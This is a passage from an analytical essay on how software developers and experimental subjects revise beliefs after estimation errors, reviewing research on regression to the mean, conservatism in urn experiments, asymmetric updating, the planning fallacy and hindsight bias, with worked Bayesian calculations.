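She also can't consistently dismiss a 65% overrun as ordinary bad luck and be 70% sure that her next result will fall within 10% of the estimate. If luck is as important as in the first calculation, only about 15% of her results will fall within that range, the same share that Jørgensen and colleagues found among their 20 developers. Being 70% sure makes sense only if errors have a standard deviation of about 0.1, in which case a 65% overrun would happen less than once in a million projects.

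### Regression towards the mean

A single extreme result deserves little weight because of regression towards the mean, which is also why a lucky estimate tends to be followed by a worse one. In *Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen, Indahl and Sjøberg trace the idea to Francis Galton, who found in the late 1800s that the children of tall parents were, on average, shorter than their parents, while the children of short parents were taller than theirs. Galton first suspected a biological force, but that would have made everyone the same height within a few generations. The effect is statistical and appears whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated.

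This matters when people base an estimate on the most similar past projects. In an example from the paper, 81 similar projects took an average of 17.5 hours per function point, a unit of software size. The three that most resemble a new project took only 5.7. They were probably lucky as well as efficient, so the researchers adjust the figure:

adjusted value = closest + (mean − closest) × (1 − c)

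Here c is the correlation between estimates made from the closest projects and the actual results. If c is 0.5, the estimate for the new project should be 5.7 + 11.8 × 0.5 = 11.6 hours per function point. This is the same kind of compromise as in the developer's calculation, with c as the weight.

The adjustment reduced the average error in all five data sets that Jørgensen and colleagues tried, for example from 39% to 31% in one and from 44% to 39% in another. The evidence is modest because they developed and tested the method on the same projects. They call the improvements in these two data sets significant, but the p-values were 0.07 and 0.09, even with one-sided tests.

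In *Software Process Improvement and Human Judgement Heuristics*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2001) also gave 38 students an invented project to estimate. The two most similar past projects had produced 300 and 1,100 lines of code per person-month, while the average for ten fairly similar projects was 1,000. Most students moved towards a broader average, but eight relied only on the two closest projects. When then told to assume that estimates based on the closest projects had been very inaccurate in the past, seven of those eight said this made no difference, although it is a good reason to give the two projects less weight. Jørgensen and Sjøberg suggest training estimators to judge how well earlier projects predict new ones.

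### Copying the last error

Correcting fully for the latest error can produce worse forecasts than never correcting. W. Edwards Deming, who taught quality management, demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel onto a target. Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* lists his rules for aiming the funnel, which include leaving it where it is and moving it after each drop by the size of the miss, in the opposite direction. Reshef notes in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* that under the second rule the process stays stable but varies more.

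The same thing happens with estimates. Suppose a developer has no bias, and luck causes an error of e₁ on one project and e₂ on the next. If she corrects her second estimate by the whole of e₁, her error will be e₂ − e₁. Its variance is 2s² instead of s², so her typical error is 41% larger. With s at 0.5, about two-thirds of her projects would take between 49% and 203% of the estimate, compared with 61% to 165% without the correction.

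If she does have a bias, b, her average squared error without correction is b² + s². Copying the last error removes the bias but makes her average squared error 2s², so it helps only if b is larger than s, which here means a long-run overrun of more than 65%.

After one project, the small correction from the first calculation makes her typical error only about 1% smaller than doing nothing would, while copying the last error makes it 31% larger. Ignoring a single overrun is therefore a much smaller mistake than overreacting to it, though ignoring ten similar overruns is harder to defend.

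*Deming's Funnel Problem* recommends dropping several marbles before moving the funnel to correct for their average position. A developer whose projects last six months can't wait for several to finish, so she is better off making a small correction after each one.

### When there is little to learn

The calculations so far assume that a result provides at least some evidence. Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2000) argue in *The Importance of NOT Learning from Experience* that practitioners often lack the information to draw any valid lesson, and should sometimes accept that they have learned nothing from a project. They give the example of a project leader who has run 18 projects.

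| | Incomplete specification | Complete specification |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 10 | 2 |
| On time | 5 | 1 |

Two-thirds of the leader's projects were late, whether they started with a complete or an incomplete specification. But he remembers that about 80% of the late ones started with an incomplete specification, and concludes that incomplete specifications make delays more likely, because he forgot to consider the projects that finished on time and those that started with a complete specification.

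Jørgensen and Sjøberg conclude that knowing whether a specification is complete does not help predict delays. That conclusion is too strong, because only three projects had a complete specification. Even if a complete specification cut the risk of delay to 40%, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least two of the three projects were late. The leader's record gives him little reason to change his mind in either direction.

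He may also have decided which specifications were incomplete only after he knew which projects were late. Even a real association might depend on something else, such as a way of working that assumes fixed requirements. Written reports don't necessarily solve these problems. One of the two researchers tried to extract lessons from project reports at a large Norwegian company, but the reports contained too little about the projects' circumstances to be useful for other projects.

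Jørgensen later used the term "organizational overlearning" in *Læring av Erfaring* ("Learning from Experience"). He points out that people who strongly want to learn from a painful experience do not always have a good opportunity to do so. A company that adds an approval step after every failed project may be an example.

The argument is a useful warning, but the paper doesn't measure how often practitioners draw false lessons, and the 18 projects are invented. The argument is also much stronger for beliefs about causes than for confidence levels, because the project leader needs a fair comparison to find out what causes delays but can find out how often his forecasts miss just by counting.

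### Good reasons to hold a belief steady

A new programming language or AI tool can make old results a poor guide to new work. Jørgensen and Sjøberg consider such changes particularly common in software development. These changes weaken the experience behind a belief as well as the evidence against it. If a developer dismisses her four misses because she has since changed tools, she should also discount the ten earlier tasks that made her 70% sure. She now knows less about her bias, so the next result should count for more. If the change raises t from 0.2 to 0.4, another 65% overrun justifies adding 22% to her estimate instead of 7%. Once she has used the new tool for a while, she can compare her errors before and after the switch.

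Differences between projects can also be a good reason to change a belief only a little. In one of their data sets, Jørgensen and colleagues found that distributed systems, which run on several computers, took more than twice as many hours per function point as centralised ones, so they used a separate average for each type. An overrun on a distributed system might be weak evidence about the next centralised one. To check whether such differences matter, a developer can write down before a project starts which earlier projects she considers similar, and see later whether that grouping predicted her errors. She needs to do this beforehand because she can always find some difference after an overrun.

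An unusual event, such as a client doubling the specification, excuses a wrong confidence level less than it excuses a wrong estimate. If clients often do this, and the developer said her intervals would be right 70% of the time whatever happened, the miss still counts against that 70%. She could keep a list of the projects she considers exceptional. If a third of her projects are on it, her intervals should allow for such events.

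Incomplete records can justify waiting before changing a belief. A manager who hears only about projects in trouble will see a higher share of overruns than actually occurs. Jørgensen and Sjøberg mention software managers who greatly overestimated how much effort their maintenance teams spent correcting errors, perhaps because corrections got more of the managers' attention. Memory is not a reliable substitute for records. When Jørgensen and colleagues asked their developers about the five tasks a year later, only eight of the 18 who replied said they remembered how long the work had taken, and they recalled about twice the actual time on average. A better check is to list every project that started in a given period, including abandoned ones, before looking up any results.

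A company that keeps records only of the contracts it won has a similar problem, because of the winner's curse. Overruns on those contracts alone don't show that its estimators are too optimistic, but the company should still expect the next contract it wins to overrun.

The most tempting reason is "I have improved since then." This was partly true for the ten Norwegian consultants, whose estimates became much more accurate. A developer can test it by stating in advance what results she would expect if she had improved. Suppose she is 80% sure that she has improved, and expects to hit the narrow range 70% of the time if she has and 20% of the time if she hasn't. Her confidence that the next project will hit the range should then be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, which is lower than the 70% she would like to claim. The table shows how further misses should change both beliefs.

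| Further misses | Probability that she has improved | Confidence in the next result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 38% |
| 3 | 17% | 29% |

One more miss leaves the claim plausible, but three make it unlikely. The test works only if she keeps to the same claim. If she decides after each miss that she has improved again, she can return to 80% every time, and no number of misses will change her mind.

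## Do people revise too little or too much in experiments?

To judge whether a developer has revised a belief far enough, we have to guess how much luck affects her projects. Psychologists avoid this problem in the laboratory by drawing chips, balls or cards from containers and telling people what the containers hold. Bayes' rule then gives one correct answer, which the psychologists can compare with people's answers.

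### Two urns of poker chips

*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) introduces its review of the field with an example from Ward Edwards, the psychologist who pioneered these experiments in the 1960s. Two urns each hold millions of chips. One is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is 70% blue and 30% red. Someone picks an urn at random and draws 12 chips, eight red and four blue. How likely is it that they came from the mostly red urn? Most people say roughly 70% or 80%.

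The calculation is easiest with odds, which start at 1 to 1. A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red urn, so each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves

odds = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

or a probability of 97%. Someone who answers 70% has given the right answer for a single red chip.

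*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments of this kind, in which people usually revised their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, a pattern psychologists call conservatism.

Benjamin combined results from 16 papers to see how large the effect is, using this formula:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and it is 30 in Edwards's example. A person whose c is 1 follows Bayes' rule, and a person whose c is below 1 revises too little. The average c was 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. With these values, the answers in Edwards's example would be 66% and 78%.

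After a single draw, c was much closer to 1, at 0.70 across paid and unpaid experiments together and 0.86 in the paid ones. People therefore revise fairly well after seeing one chip but poorly after seeing a dozen. Benjamin found nine papers that varied only the number of draws, and all nine reported more under-revision with more draws. Phillips and Edwards, however, reported that conservatism stayed constant as the amount of data grew.

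Several studies showed participants the chips one at a time and asked for a new probability after each. A third to a half of participants did not change their answer after a given chip. Developer A, whose confidence was the same at the end as at the start, behaved much like many people in these urn experiments.

### Rival accounts of conservatism

One explanation for under-revision is that people overestimate how much samples vary. In Edwards's example, the mostly blue urn produces eight red chips out of 12 less than 1% of the time. Someone who thinks this happens much more often will see the sample as weaker evidence than it is. Benjamin describes a 1968 study by Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards that asked 24 students how likely various samples were. For samples of five and eight chips, the students gave too much probability to unusual results. When the researchers put these beliefs into Bayes'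 rule, the results closely matched the students' answers about the urns. Another study, with 17 participants, found much the same. But this doesn't easily explain under-revision after a single chip, because people who have just read that an urn is 70% red presumably know that the chance of a red chip is 70%.

Other psychologists thought that people understand each chip but combine the chips badly. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, defended a third account, in which the error is in the answers people give, because they avoid stating extreme probabilities. If so, a person who says 80% may privately be much surer, and her actions could be more sensible than her answers.

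People may also doubt what the experimenter tells them. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the draw has nothing to do with the urn, one red chip should move her to 66%, not 70%. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that such doubt makes people under-react to surprises in every experiment it considers. Such a person looks conservative but is reasonable given her doubts. These explanations are compatible, and Benjamin still considers the first three the leading candidates half a century later.

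### Strength and weight

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky doubted that conservatism fully explained how people revise their beliefs, since people often jump to conclusions. In one of their studies, which Benjamin describes, two-thirds of the cards in one deck had one mark and two-thirds of those in the other deck had a different mark. Different groups learned that a sample contained four cards with the first mark and two with the second, eight and four, or 40 and 20. The correct probabilities that the sample came from the first deck are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%. The median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%, so people judged by the proportion of cards with each mark and ignored the size of the sample.

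Griffin and Tversky (2012), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, first published in 1992, proposed the more general rule that people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) and too little to its weight (how reliable it is). Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, illustrate this with a coin that favours either heads or tails by 70% to 30%. Getting 32 heads in 60 flips is better evidence that the coin favours heads than getting four in five, although four in five looks more convincing. The 60 flips have four more heads than tails and the five flips have three more, so the correct probabilities that the coin favours heads are 97% and 93%.

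Griffin and Tversky gave students 12 such problems, with samples of 3 to 33, and estimated how much the proportion and the sample size affected their answers. Under Bayes' rule, both effects would be 1. They reported 0.81 for the proportion and 0.31 for the sample size. Benjamin calculated 1.02 and 0.17 from their published medians and could not explain the difference. By either calculation, the students gave sample size far too little weight.

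In another of their experiments, the two hypotheses were either far apart or close together. One was always that a certain result comes up 60% of the time, and the other was that it comes up either 25% or 50% of the time. The table shows the median answers for 12 draws.

| Times the result came up | Answer, alternative 25% | Correct | Answer, alternative 50% | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60% | 95% | 55% | 54% |
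| 8 | 70% | 98% | 66% | 64% |
| 9 | 80% | 99.8% | 75% | 72% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | 85% | 80% |

People gave similar answers whether the hypotheses were far apart or close together, although the same draws are strong evidence in the first case and weak evidence in the second. They revised far too little in the first case and slightly too much in the second.

### Noticing that something has changed

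A developer who has changed tools or gained experience faces a harder problem, because she has to judge whether her old record still applies. Massey and Wu studied this with 40 people at the University of Chicago. A computer drew balls from a mostly red urn, but before each draw it might switch permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants knew the chance of a switch before each draw (2%, 5%, 10% or 20%) and the share of balls in each urn that were its main colour (60%, 75% or 90%). After each ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

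The researchers expected people to focus on the colour of the balls and neglect the process that produced them. When the urns were very mixed and switches were rare, a blue ball should typically have raised participants' estimates of the probability of a switch by 5.6 percentage points, but they rose by 2.2. When the urns were distinct and switches were common, the estimates should have risen by 23.1 points, but they rose by 11.6.

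Participants revised too little in 11 of the 12 conditions, so the theory is about where people under-react most. The shortfall in percentage points was larger where the evidence was strong, as Massey and Wu predicted, but as a share of the correct change it was larger where the evidence was weak. The theory gets better support from a model Massey and Wu fitted to all the answers, in which the equivalent of c was 1.78 for the most mixed urns and 0.78 for the most distinct. Participants also overestimated the chance of a switch when switches were rare and underestimated it when they were common.

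Participants learned after every sequence of ten balls whether and when the switch had happened. The neglect was worst in the first few sequences, but it persisted through all 18.

### Weak and strong signals

Benjamin concludes that under-revision is "by far the dominant direction of bias." But most experiments used fairly strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that his survey lists over 500 sets of experimental conditions from 21 papers on problems with two symmetric hypotheses. In all of them, a single draw would point to the right answer at least 60% of the time.

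They therefore tested weaker evidence too. A computer chose one of two decks at random, and 500 people recruited online saw one card from it and gave the probability of each deck. In one version of the task, a card might point to the right deck anywhere from just over 50% to 95% of the time, with 16 levels of strength in all. Augenblick and colleagues define strength as S = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], where p is the probability that the card points to the right deck, and found that people's answers fitted this formula:

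perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

The table shows what it predicts.

| Correct probability | Typical answer according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 70% | 68% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 95% | 88% |

People treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. They revised too much after weak cards and too little after strong ones, with the switch at a card strength of about 64%. The excess after one weak card was only a percentage point or two, while the shortfall after a strong card was much larger. The switching point also varied with deck size, from 61% with decks of 337 cards to 68% with decks of 1,665.

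Augenblick and colleagues think that people are unsure how strong a piece of evidence is and fall back on a moderate estimate, so they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Two findings support this explanation. People whose answers were more erratic made larger errors of both kinds, and both errors shrank over 12 rounds of practice. People also seem to stop overreacting to weak evidence when they get more of it, because participants gave three cards less weight than a single card that justified the same conclusion. But everyone saw the single cards first, so they may just have grown more cautious.

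Participants also tended to buy too much weak evidence and too little strong evidence. Most bought at least one card even when cards pointed to the right deck only 55% of the time and weren't worth their price. When cards were right 73% of the time, the best choice was to buy three, but 81% of participants bought fewer.

The researchers analysed over five million sports bets and over four million daily prices of stock options to see whether the pattern holds when more money is at stake. News that arrives long before a match ends or an option expires is usually weak evidence about the outcome, while late news is stronger evidence. Prices moved too much early on and too little, or about the right amount, near the end. This fits the experiment, though prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk.

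Augenblick and colleagues write that an experiment by Ba, Bohren and Imas confirmed many of their own laboratory findings. But *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports over-reaction in every version of its experiment. On its measure, where 1 is the correct reaction, people scored 2.1 with abstract urns and 3.3 when the same kind of problem came as a story with background information. So people don't always revise too little, even in simple tasks.

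Benjamin writes that people may also revise too much when new evidence agrees with what they already believe, or when it contradicts a belief they had very good reason to hold. The second can happen because people tend to give their prior too little weight.

### Good and bad news about oneself

An overrun, unlike a draw from an urn, can reflect badly on the person who made the estimate. Some researchers have therefore tested whether people change their beliefs more after good news about themselves than after bad news. They call this difference asymmetric updating.

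Benjamin describes an influential experiment by Möbius, Niederle and colleagues in which participants took an IQ test and then estimated the probability that they had scored in the top half. They received four signals, each of which was correct 75% of the time. The value of c was 0.27 for good news and 0.17 for bad news. Someone who started at 50% would rise to about 57% after one good signal or fall to about 45% after one bad signal, instead of the correct 75% or 25%. Participants revised more after good news than after bad news, but this difference was small compared with how much they under-revised after both.

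The participants then did the same task for a robot whose chance of success started at about the level they had given themselves. They revised more for the robot, and equally for good and bad news. This resembles the finding that outsiders judged developers' estimates more realistically than the developers did, with the advantage that the same people made both judgements. However, this result holds only after the researchers excluded anyone who never revised in the right direction or who revised at least once in the wrong direction. Among all participants, the asymmetry between good and bad news appeared for the robot too, which is hard to explain by pride.

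Results from other experiments are mixed. In Benjamin's count of similar studies in economics, three found a stronger response to good news, three found a stronger response to bad news at least in some conditions, and five found no difference. One of the first three, by Eil and Rao, found a stronger response to good news when people learned how others rated their beauty, but not when they learned about their IQ. Barron's *Belief updating* found no asymmetry when only money was at stake, and its participants on average revised by close to the correct amount.

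Coutts (2017), in *Good News and Bad News are Still News*, found that people gave more weight to bad news than to good news. The published version, Coutts (2025), compares beliefs about one's own performance, beliefs that affect only one's earnings and beliefs about neutral facts. People revised all three in similar ways, so the asymmetry there probably did not come from a wish to think well of oneself.

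The findings may conflict because participants cared more about the result in some experiments than in others. *Optimistic belief updating and ex post rationalization* tested this by changing how relevant an IQ test seemed to participants' self-image. When the test seemed more relevant, they revised more optimistically. That could explain why some studies find an asymmetry and others none, but not why participants sometimes give more weight to bad news.

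The experiments also differed in what people believed beforehand and in how informative the news was, but neither difference seems to be enough to explain the conflicting results. Three studies took prior beliefs into account and still reached different conclusions. Coutts used a design similar to that of Möbius and colleagues, but with signals that were correct 67% of the time instead of 75%, and got the opposite result.

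Psychologists have found the asymmetry much more consistently with another method. They ask people how likely they are to suffer misfortunes such as car theft, tell them how common each one is, and ask again. In the early studies, people who received good news had started with more pessimistic beliefs than those who received bad news, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Later researchers avoided this problem by inventing the figures and assigning them at random, and still found that people revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad. It is unclear why the two research traditions disagree. The best prediction from both is that a developer who hears that her estimate was wrong will revise it too little, whether or not she is especially resistant to bad news.

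### How strong a signal is a project?

The likelihood ratio also lets us compare the strength of evidence from project results with that from cards and chips. Suppose the developer from the earlier calculations wants to know whether she has no bias or a long-run overrun of 22%. Her projects typically vary by about 0.5 on the logarithmic scale because of luck. The table compares several invented results, with averages taken on the logarithmic scale. The last row instead concerns whether her 80% intervals catch 80% of results or only 40%.

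| Result | Likelihood ratio | Equivalent to a card that is right |
|---|---|---|
| One project overruns by 65% | 1.4 | 58% of the time |
| Twenty projects overrun by 20% on average | 3.7 | 79% of the time |
| Ten projects overrun by 65% on average | 25 | 96% of the time |
| One result falls outside an 80% interval | 3 | 75% of the time |

The single large overrun has strength but little weight. If people judge projects the way they judge cards, the developer will overreact to it and underreact to the other three. This would fit the Norwegian professionals, whose estimates seemed to swing after each task, while most barely lowered their confidence after repeated misses. But this is an after-the-fact comparison, and the swings may have had other causes.

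A miss is especially informative when the person was nearly certain. Developer A was at least 95% sure that each task would take between half and double his estimate. Each miss is at least eight times as likely if those ranges contain only 60% of his results as it is if his confidence is justified. Luck, differences between projects and outside events make a result weaker evidence, as in the earlier examples.

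The developer has to work out these ratios herself, whereas participants in experiments are given the numbers they need. She doesn't know how much her projects vary by chance, and she and her manager might reasonably disagree about it, so they could draw different conclusions from the same overrun without either breaking Bayes' rule. The "22% or nothing" choice is also artificial, since her true bias could be any size.

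Chips drawn in an experiment are independent, but results at work often share a cause. Benjamin cites Winkler and Murphy's argument that people are used to related results, so they discount repeated evidence in the laboratory too, where doing so is a mistake. He replies that nobody has shown what real-world processes are typically like.

Realistic settings do not consistently make people more or less accurate. Benjamin cites one experiment in which accounting students showed less conservatism when the task concerned accounting instead of urns. In another, people neglected prior probabilities more when trading stocks than when the same market involved balls and urns. Neither experiment tests whether people think of the evidence at all. Participants answer just after seeing the evidence, while a developer reading a new specification may not think about her last project.

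## Why does a past overrun not enter the next estimate?

A developer can learn from her last project only if she thinks about it when she estimates the next one. Even then, she might remember it as shorter than it was, blame the overrun on something that won't happen again, believe she had expected it all along, or avoid the details because failing was unpleasant. Psychologists have studied each of these explanations, mostly with students and people recruited online. The explanations apply only when the estimate is sincere, not when a company bids low on purpose.

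### Leaving the past out

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two ways of predicting how long a task will take. A planner can work out the steps of the task or look at how long similar tasks took. They defined the planning fallacy as being confident that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. Someone who doesn't know how earlier projects went may be just as wrong, but isn't committing this fallacy.

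Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. Each student gave a best guess, a date assuming everything went as well as possible, and a date assuming everything went as poorly as possible.

| Forecast | Predicted days | Actual days | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
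| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 11% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 49% |

About half the students missed even their worst-case date. The average delay was longer than the figures in days, which leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Still, students who expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between best guesses and actual times.

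The students seem to have believed their forecasts. In a second study, students were 74% sure on average that they would finish a piece of coursework by the time they predicted, but only 37% did. Students who were told beforehand that the researchers would check the accuracy of their predictions were just as optimistic as the others.

The researchers asked another group of students to think aloud while they made their predictions. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about how the work would proceed and 3% were about what might go wrong. Only 7% were about past projects, mostly ones that had gone well.

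These reports do not capture everything that influenced the predictions. The students rarely mentioned their deadlines either, yet their predictions followed the deadlines closely. Students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to have mentioned past projects than those who finished late.

A fourth study therefore tried to change what people thought about. In it, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. A control group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish this time if they kept to their usual pattern, and described a plausible way that could happen.

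| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished in time | Average size of error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Connected it to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Remembering past assignments made little difference to the students' predictions. They recalled typically finishing about a day before the deadline, but still predicted that they would finish this assignment well before then. Connecting the past to the present task removed the optimistic bias, but the typical error was as large as before because some students were now too pessimistic. This would be a limited improvement for a manager who has to set a date for a single project.

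It is also unclear why the method worked. The third group had to imagine finishing late, and Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that this alone may have made them more cautious. A related remedy has had mixed results. In 2004, Sanna and Schwarz reported that students overcame the planning fallacy by listing reasons they might do badly in an exam, but Munnich, Ortega and colleagues could not replicate this in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018).

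Copying the past would not have helped either. If the students had finished a day before the deadline, as they had in the past, they would have taken about nine days on average, but they took less than seven. They had good reason to be more optimistic than their record, but their estimates were too low.

In a final study, other students predicted when members of the control group would finish. Almost half of these observers mentioned the person's past, compared with 2% of the people doing the assignment. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, against an actual 6.8, so they were too pessimistic, and they were no more accurate than the people doing the assignment. Even observers who saw only the person's plans, not their earlier assignments, predicted 8.0 days. Something other than past results must have made them cautious, perhaps the fact that they were judging someone else's plan.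 The professionals who judged the Norwegian developers' estimates may have been more realistic for the same reason.

### Misremembering the past

In 2005, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie argued that people's memories of past tasks are often not good enough to help them predict, because people remember tasks as shorter than they were. This challenges the explanation that people predict badly because they ignore their memories, which assumes those memories would help. A developer who spent 30 hours on a job and remembers 22 could estimate 22 for a similar job and sincerely believe she is learning from experience.

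Griffin and Buehler replied that their own account made no prediction in many areas where the memory account seemed to predict better. Roy and colleagues answered that they had never said only one theory could be right. They think that underestimation almost certainly has several causes, but that ignoring memories can't be the whole explanation if the memories are biased too.

The two sides may partly be explaining different errors. Buehler's students predicted a completion date, which depends on when someone starts the work as well as how long it takes. Remembering one-hour assignments as taking 40 minutes would not make someone finish a day late. In the second study, coursework with a deadline was due in 12.9 days on average. Students predicted they would finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0, so they seem to have used much of the time available. Effort estimates are in work-hours, so misremembering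 how long past work took could distort them more.

Unfamiliar tasks help separate the two accounts. If people underestimate because they misremember past work, they shouldn't consistently underestimate work they have never done. If they underestimate because they plan the task and ignore the past, they should underestimate unfamiliar work too. The pianists that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe fit the memory account, since they overestimated pieces they had only recently learned and underestimated the ones they knew extremely well. The companies that bid for the same software project do not fit it, because those without documented experience of similar projects bid much less than the others. However, bids also depend on how badly a company wants the work.

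Memories and predictions of how long a task takes tend to be wrong in the same direction. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks of less than two minutes and underestimate long ones, both when remembering and when predicting. We would expect this if predictions come from memories. But people who are unsure how long a task takes may instead guess a middling figure in both cases, so that neither error causes the other.

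Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) ran a more direct test by correcting people's memory, reported in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*. In the first two experiments, they told students how long a similar task had actually taken them, then asked them to predict how long they would need to count paper or write an essay. In the third, they told people at places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades the average time that others had taken. Predictions became more accurate in all three experiments, whereas Buehler's students became less biased but no more accurate.

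This is the best evidence for the memory account, though it doesn't rule out the other account. A person who has just seen a measured time can't easily ignore the past, so seeing the figure may have reminded people to consider the past as well as corrected their memory of it. In a clearer test, researchers would ask one group to recall their earlier time and use it, and give another group the measured time with the same instruction. If only the second group predicted accurately, inaccurate memories would be the cause of the error.

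There is little evidence that software developers remember their work as taking less time than it did. When Jørgensen and colleagues asked their developers a year later, most of those who replied didn't claim to remember their hours, and those who did recalled too many on average. For many developers, the problem may be that they have no usable memory of their hours, rather than a biased one.

### Explaining the past away

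People can also remember an overrun correctly and decide that it has no bearing on the next project. Buehler and colleagues imagine an academic who takes home more work than she can finish and blames her in-laws' visit. The next weekend they are away, so she expects to finish everything. She may be right about the visit, but she overlooks the possibility that something else will interrupt her.

Earlier psychologists had found that people tend to explain away their own bad results, and that they usually attribute their own behaviour to circumstances while observers attribute it to character. A developer who delivers late may feel she was unlucky, while her colleagues may think she procrastinates.

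Buehler and colleagues compared such explanations in two studies. In the think-aloud study, students explained a time they had finished later than expected and a time a friend had. Assistants then rated the explanations. In the computer-assignment study, students rated their own explanations for finishing late or on time. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

| The cause was | Own lateness | Friend's lateness | Finished late | Finished on time |
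|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the person's control or character | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Temporary | 4.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Specific to that kind of task | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

The differences in the first row were small, and neither was statistically significant. Students who were late didn't clearly blame other people or circumstances more, but they did see the cause as less likely to recur. Someone can accept full responsibility for an overrun ("I was lazy that week") and still expect to do better next time. If developers think the same way, telling them to stop making excuses may not improve their estimates.

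The students' explanations may also have been accurate. Those who recalled being late may have picked an occasion that really was unusual. Students who finished on time may have had steadier lives, so they would have been correct to see the causes as lasting. Neither study examined whether a student's explanation influenced their next prediction, so this part of the argument remains untested.

Even a series of correct explanations can lead to a bad forecast. Suppose ten different problems could delay a project, each with a 10% chance and independent of the others. The chance that at least one occurs is

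1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

After each project, the developer can truthfully say that the cause of the delay was unlikely and will probably not recur. But she should still expect some kind of delay on about two projects in three, which she can see only by counting delays regardless of cause.

This explanation fits the Norwegian experiments better than the previous two. The developers in the review group had their results in front of them, so they had not overlooked or misremembered them. But they treated each miss as a problem to fix, and the students often treated very large overruns as exceptions. Both groups could therefore accept the result and remain as confident as before.

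### Thinking one knew it all along

A surprising result should make people reconsider their beliefs, but hindsight bias can take away the surprise. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, write that the bias can involve a distorted memory of one's own forecast or a belief that the outcome was objectively likely. Researchers have found it in judgements of labour disputes, terrorist attacks and medical diagnoses, among other things.

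The effect on learning could be large. Suppose a developer gives each job a 10% chance of taking more than one and a half times her estimate, and five of the next ten jobs do. If 10% were right, five or more such overruns would happen only about once in 600 sets of ten jobs, so she should conclude that 10% was far too low. But if after each job she misremembers the chance she gave as about 50%, five out of ten is what she would expect. She then finds no error to correct, and may give the next job a 10% chance as well.

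Believing that the outcome was obvious could mislead an estimator even if she remembers her forecast. She may decide that anyone could have foreseen the client changing the specification, and that she only has to watch for it next time. She would then learn something about this client but not how often she overlooks such things.

Baruch Fischhoff's classic 1975 experiment tested how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement of how likely it was. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication and two failures, which date from 2024 and 2025. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found hindsight bias with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, conventionally a medium effect. Chen and colleagues also used 608 participants to repeat a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff,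 and again found hindsight bias, with an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

Hindsight bias probably exists, though it may appear less reliably than its fame suggests. These replications don't show whether it stops people from revising their beliefs. It also can't explain much of the Norwegian result, where most developers stayed overconfident even though they had written down their probabilities. Hindsight bias is a more plausible explanation in ordinary workplaces, where a developer may never have stated a probability and can't look up how sure she was.

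### Turning away from failure

These explanations all assume that people take in the result. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) argues that people stop paying attention to failure because it hurts their self-esteem. Across five studies with 1,674 participants, people learned less from being told they were wrong than from being told they were right.

In one version of their game, participants see two symbols from an invented script and guess which one represents an animal. They then learn whether they guessed correctly, which tells them the right answer either way because there are only two symbols. Later they see the same symbols and earn a bonus if they correctly say which one represents a non-living object.

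In *You Think Failure is Hard?* (2022), Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach describe an experiment in which over 300 telemarketers answered questions about customer service. Those who were told that their answers were wrong did no better than chance on a later test. In another version, people learned less from failure than from success even when the bonus was many times the payment for taking part. In a further study, people learned as much from watching someone else fail as from watching someone else succeed. The researchers attribute this to the observers' self-esteem not being at stake.

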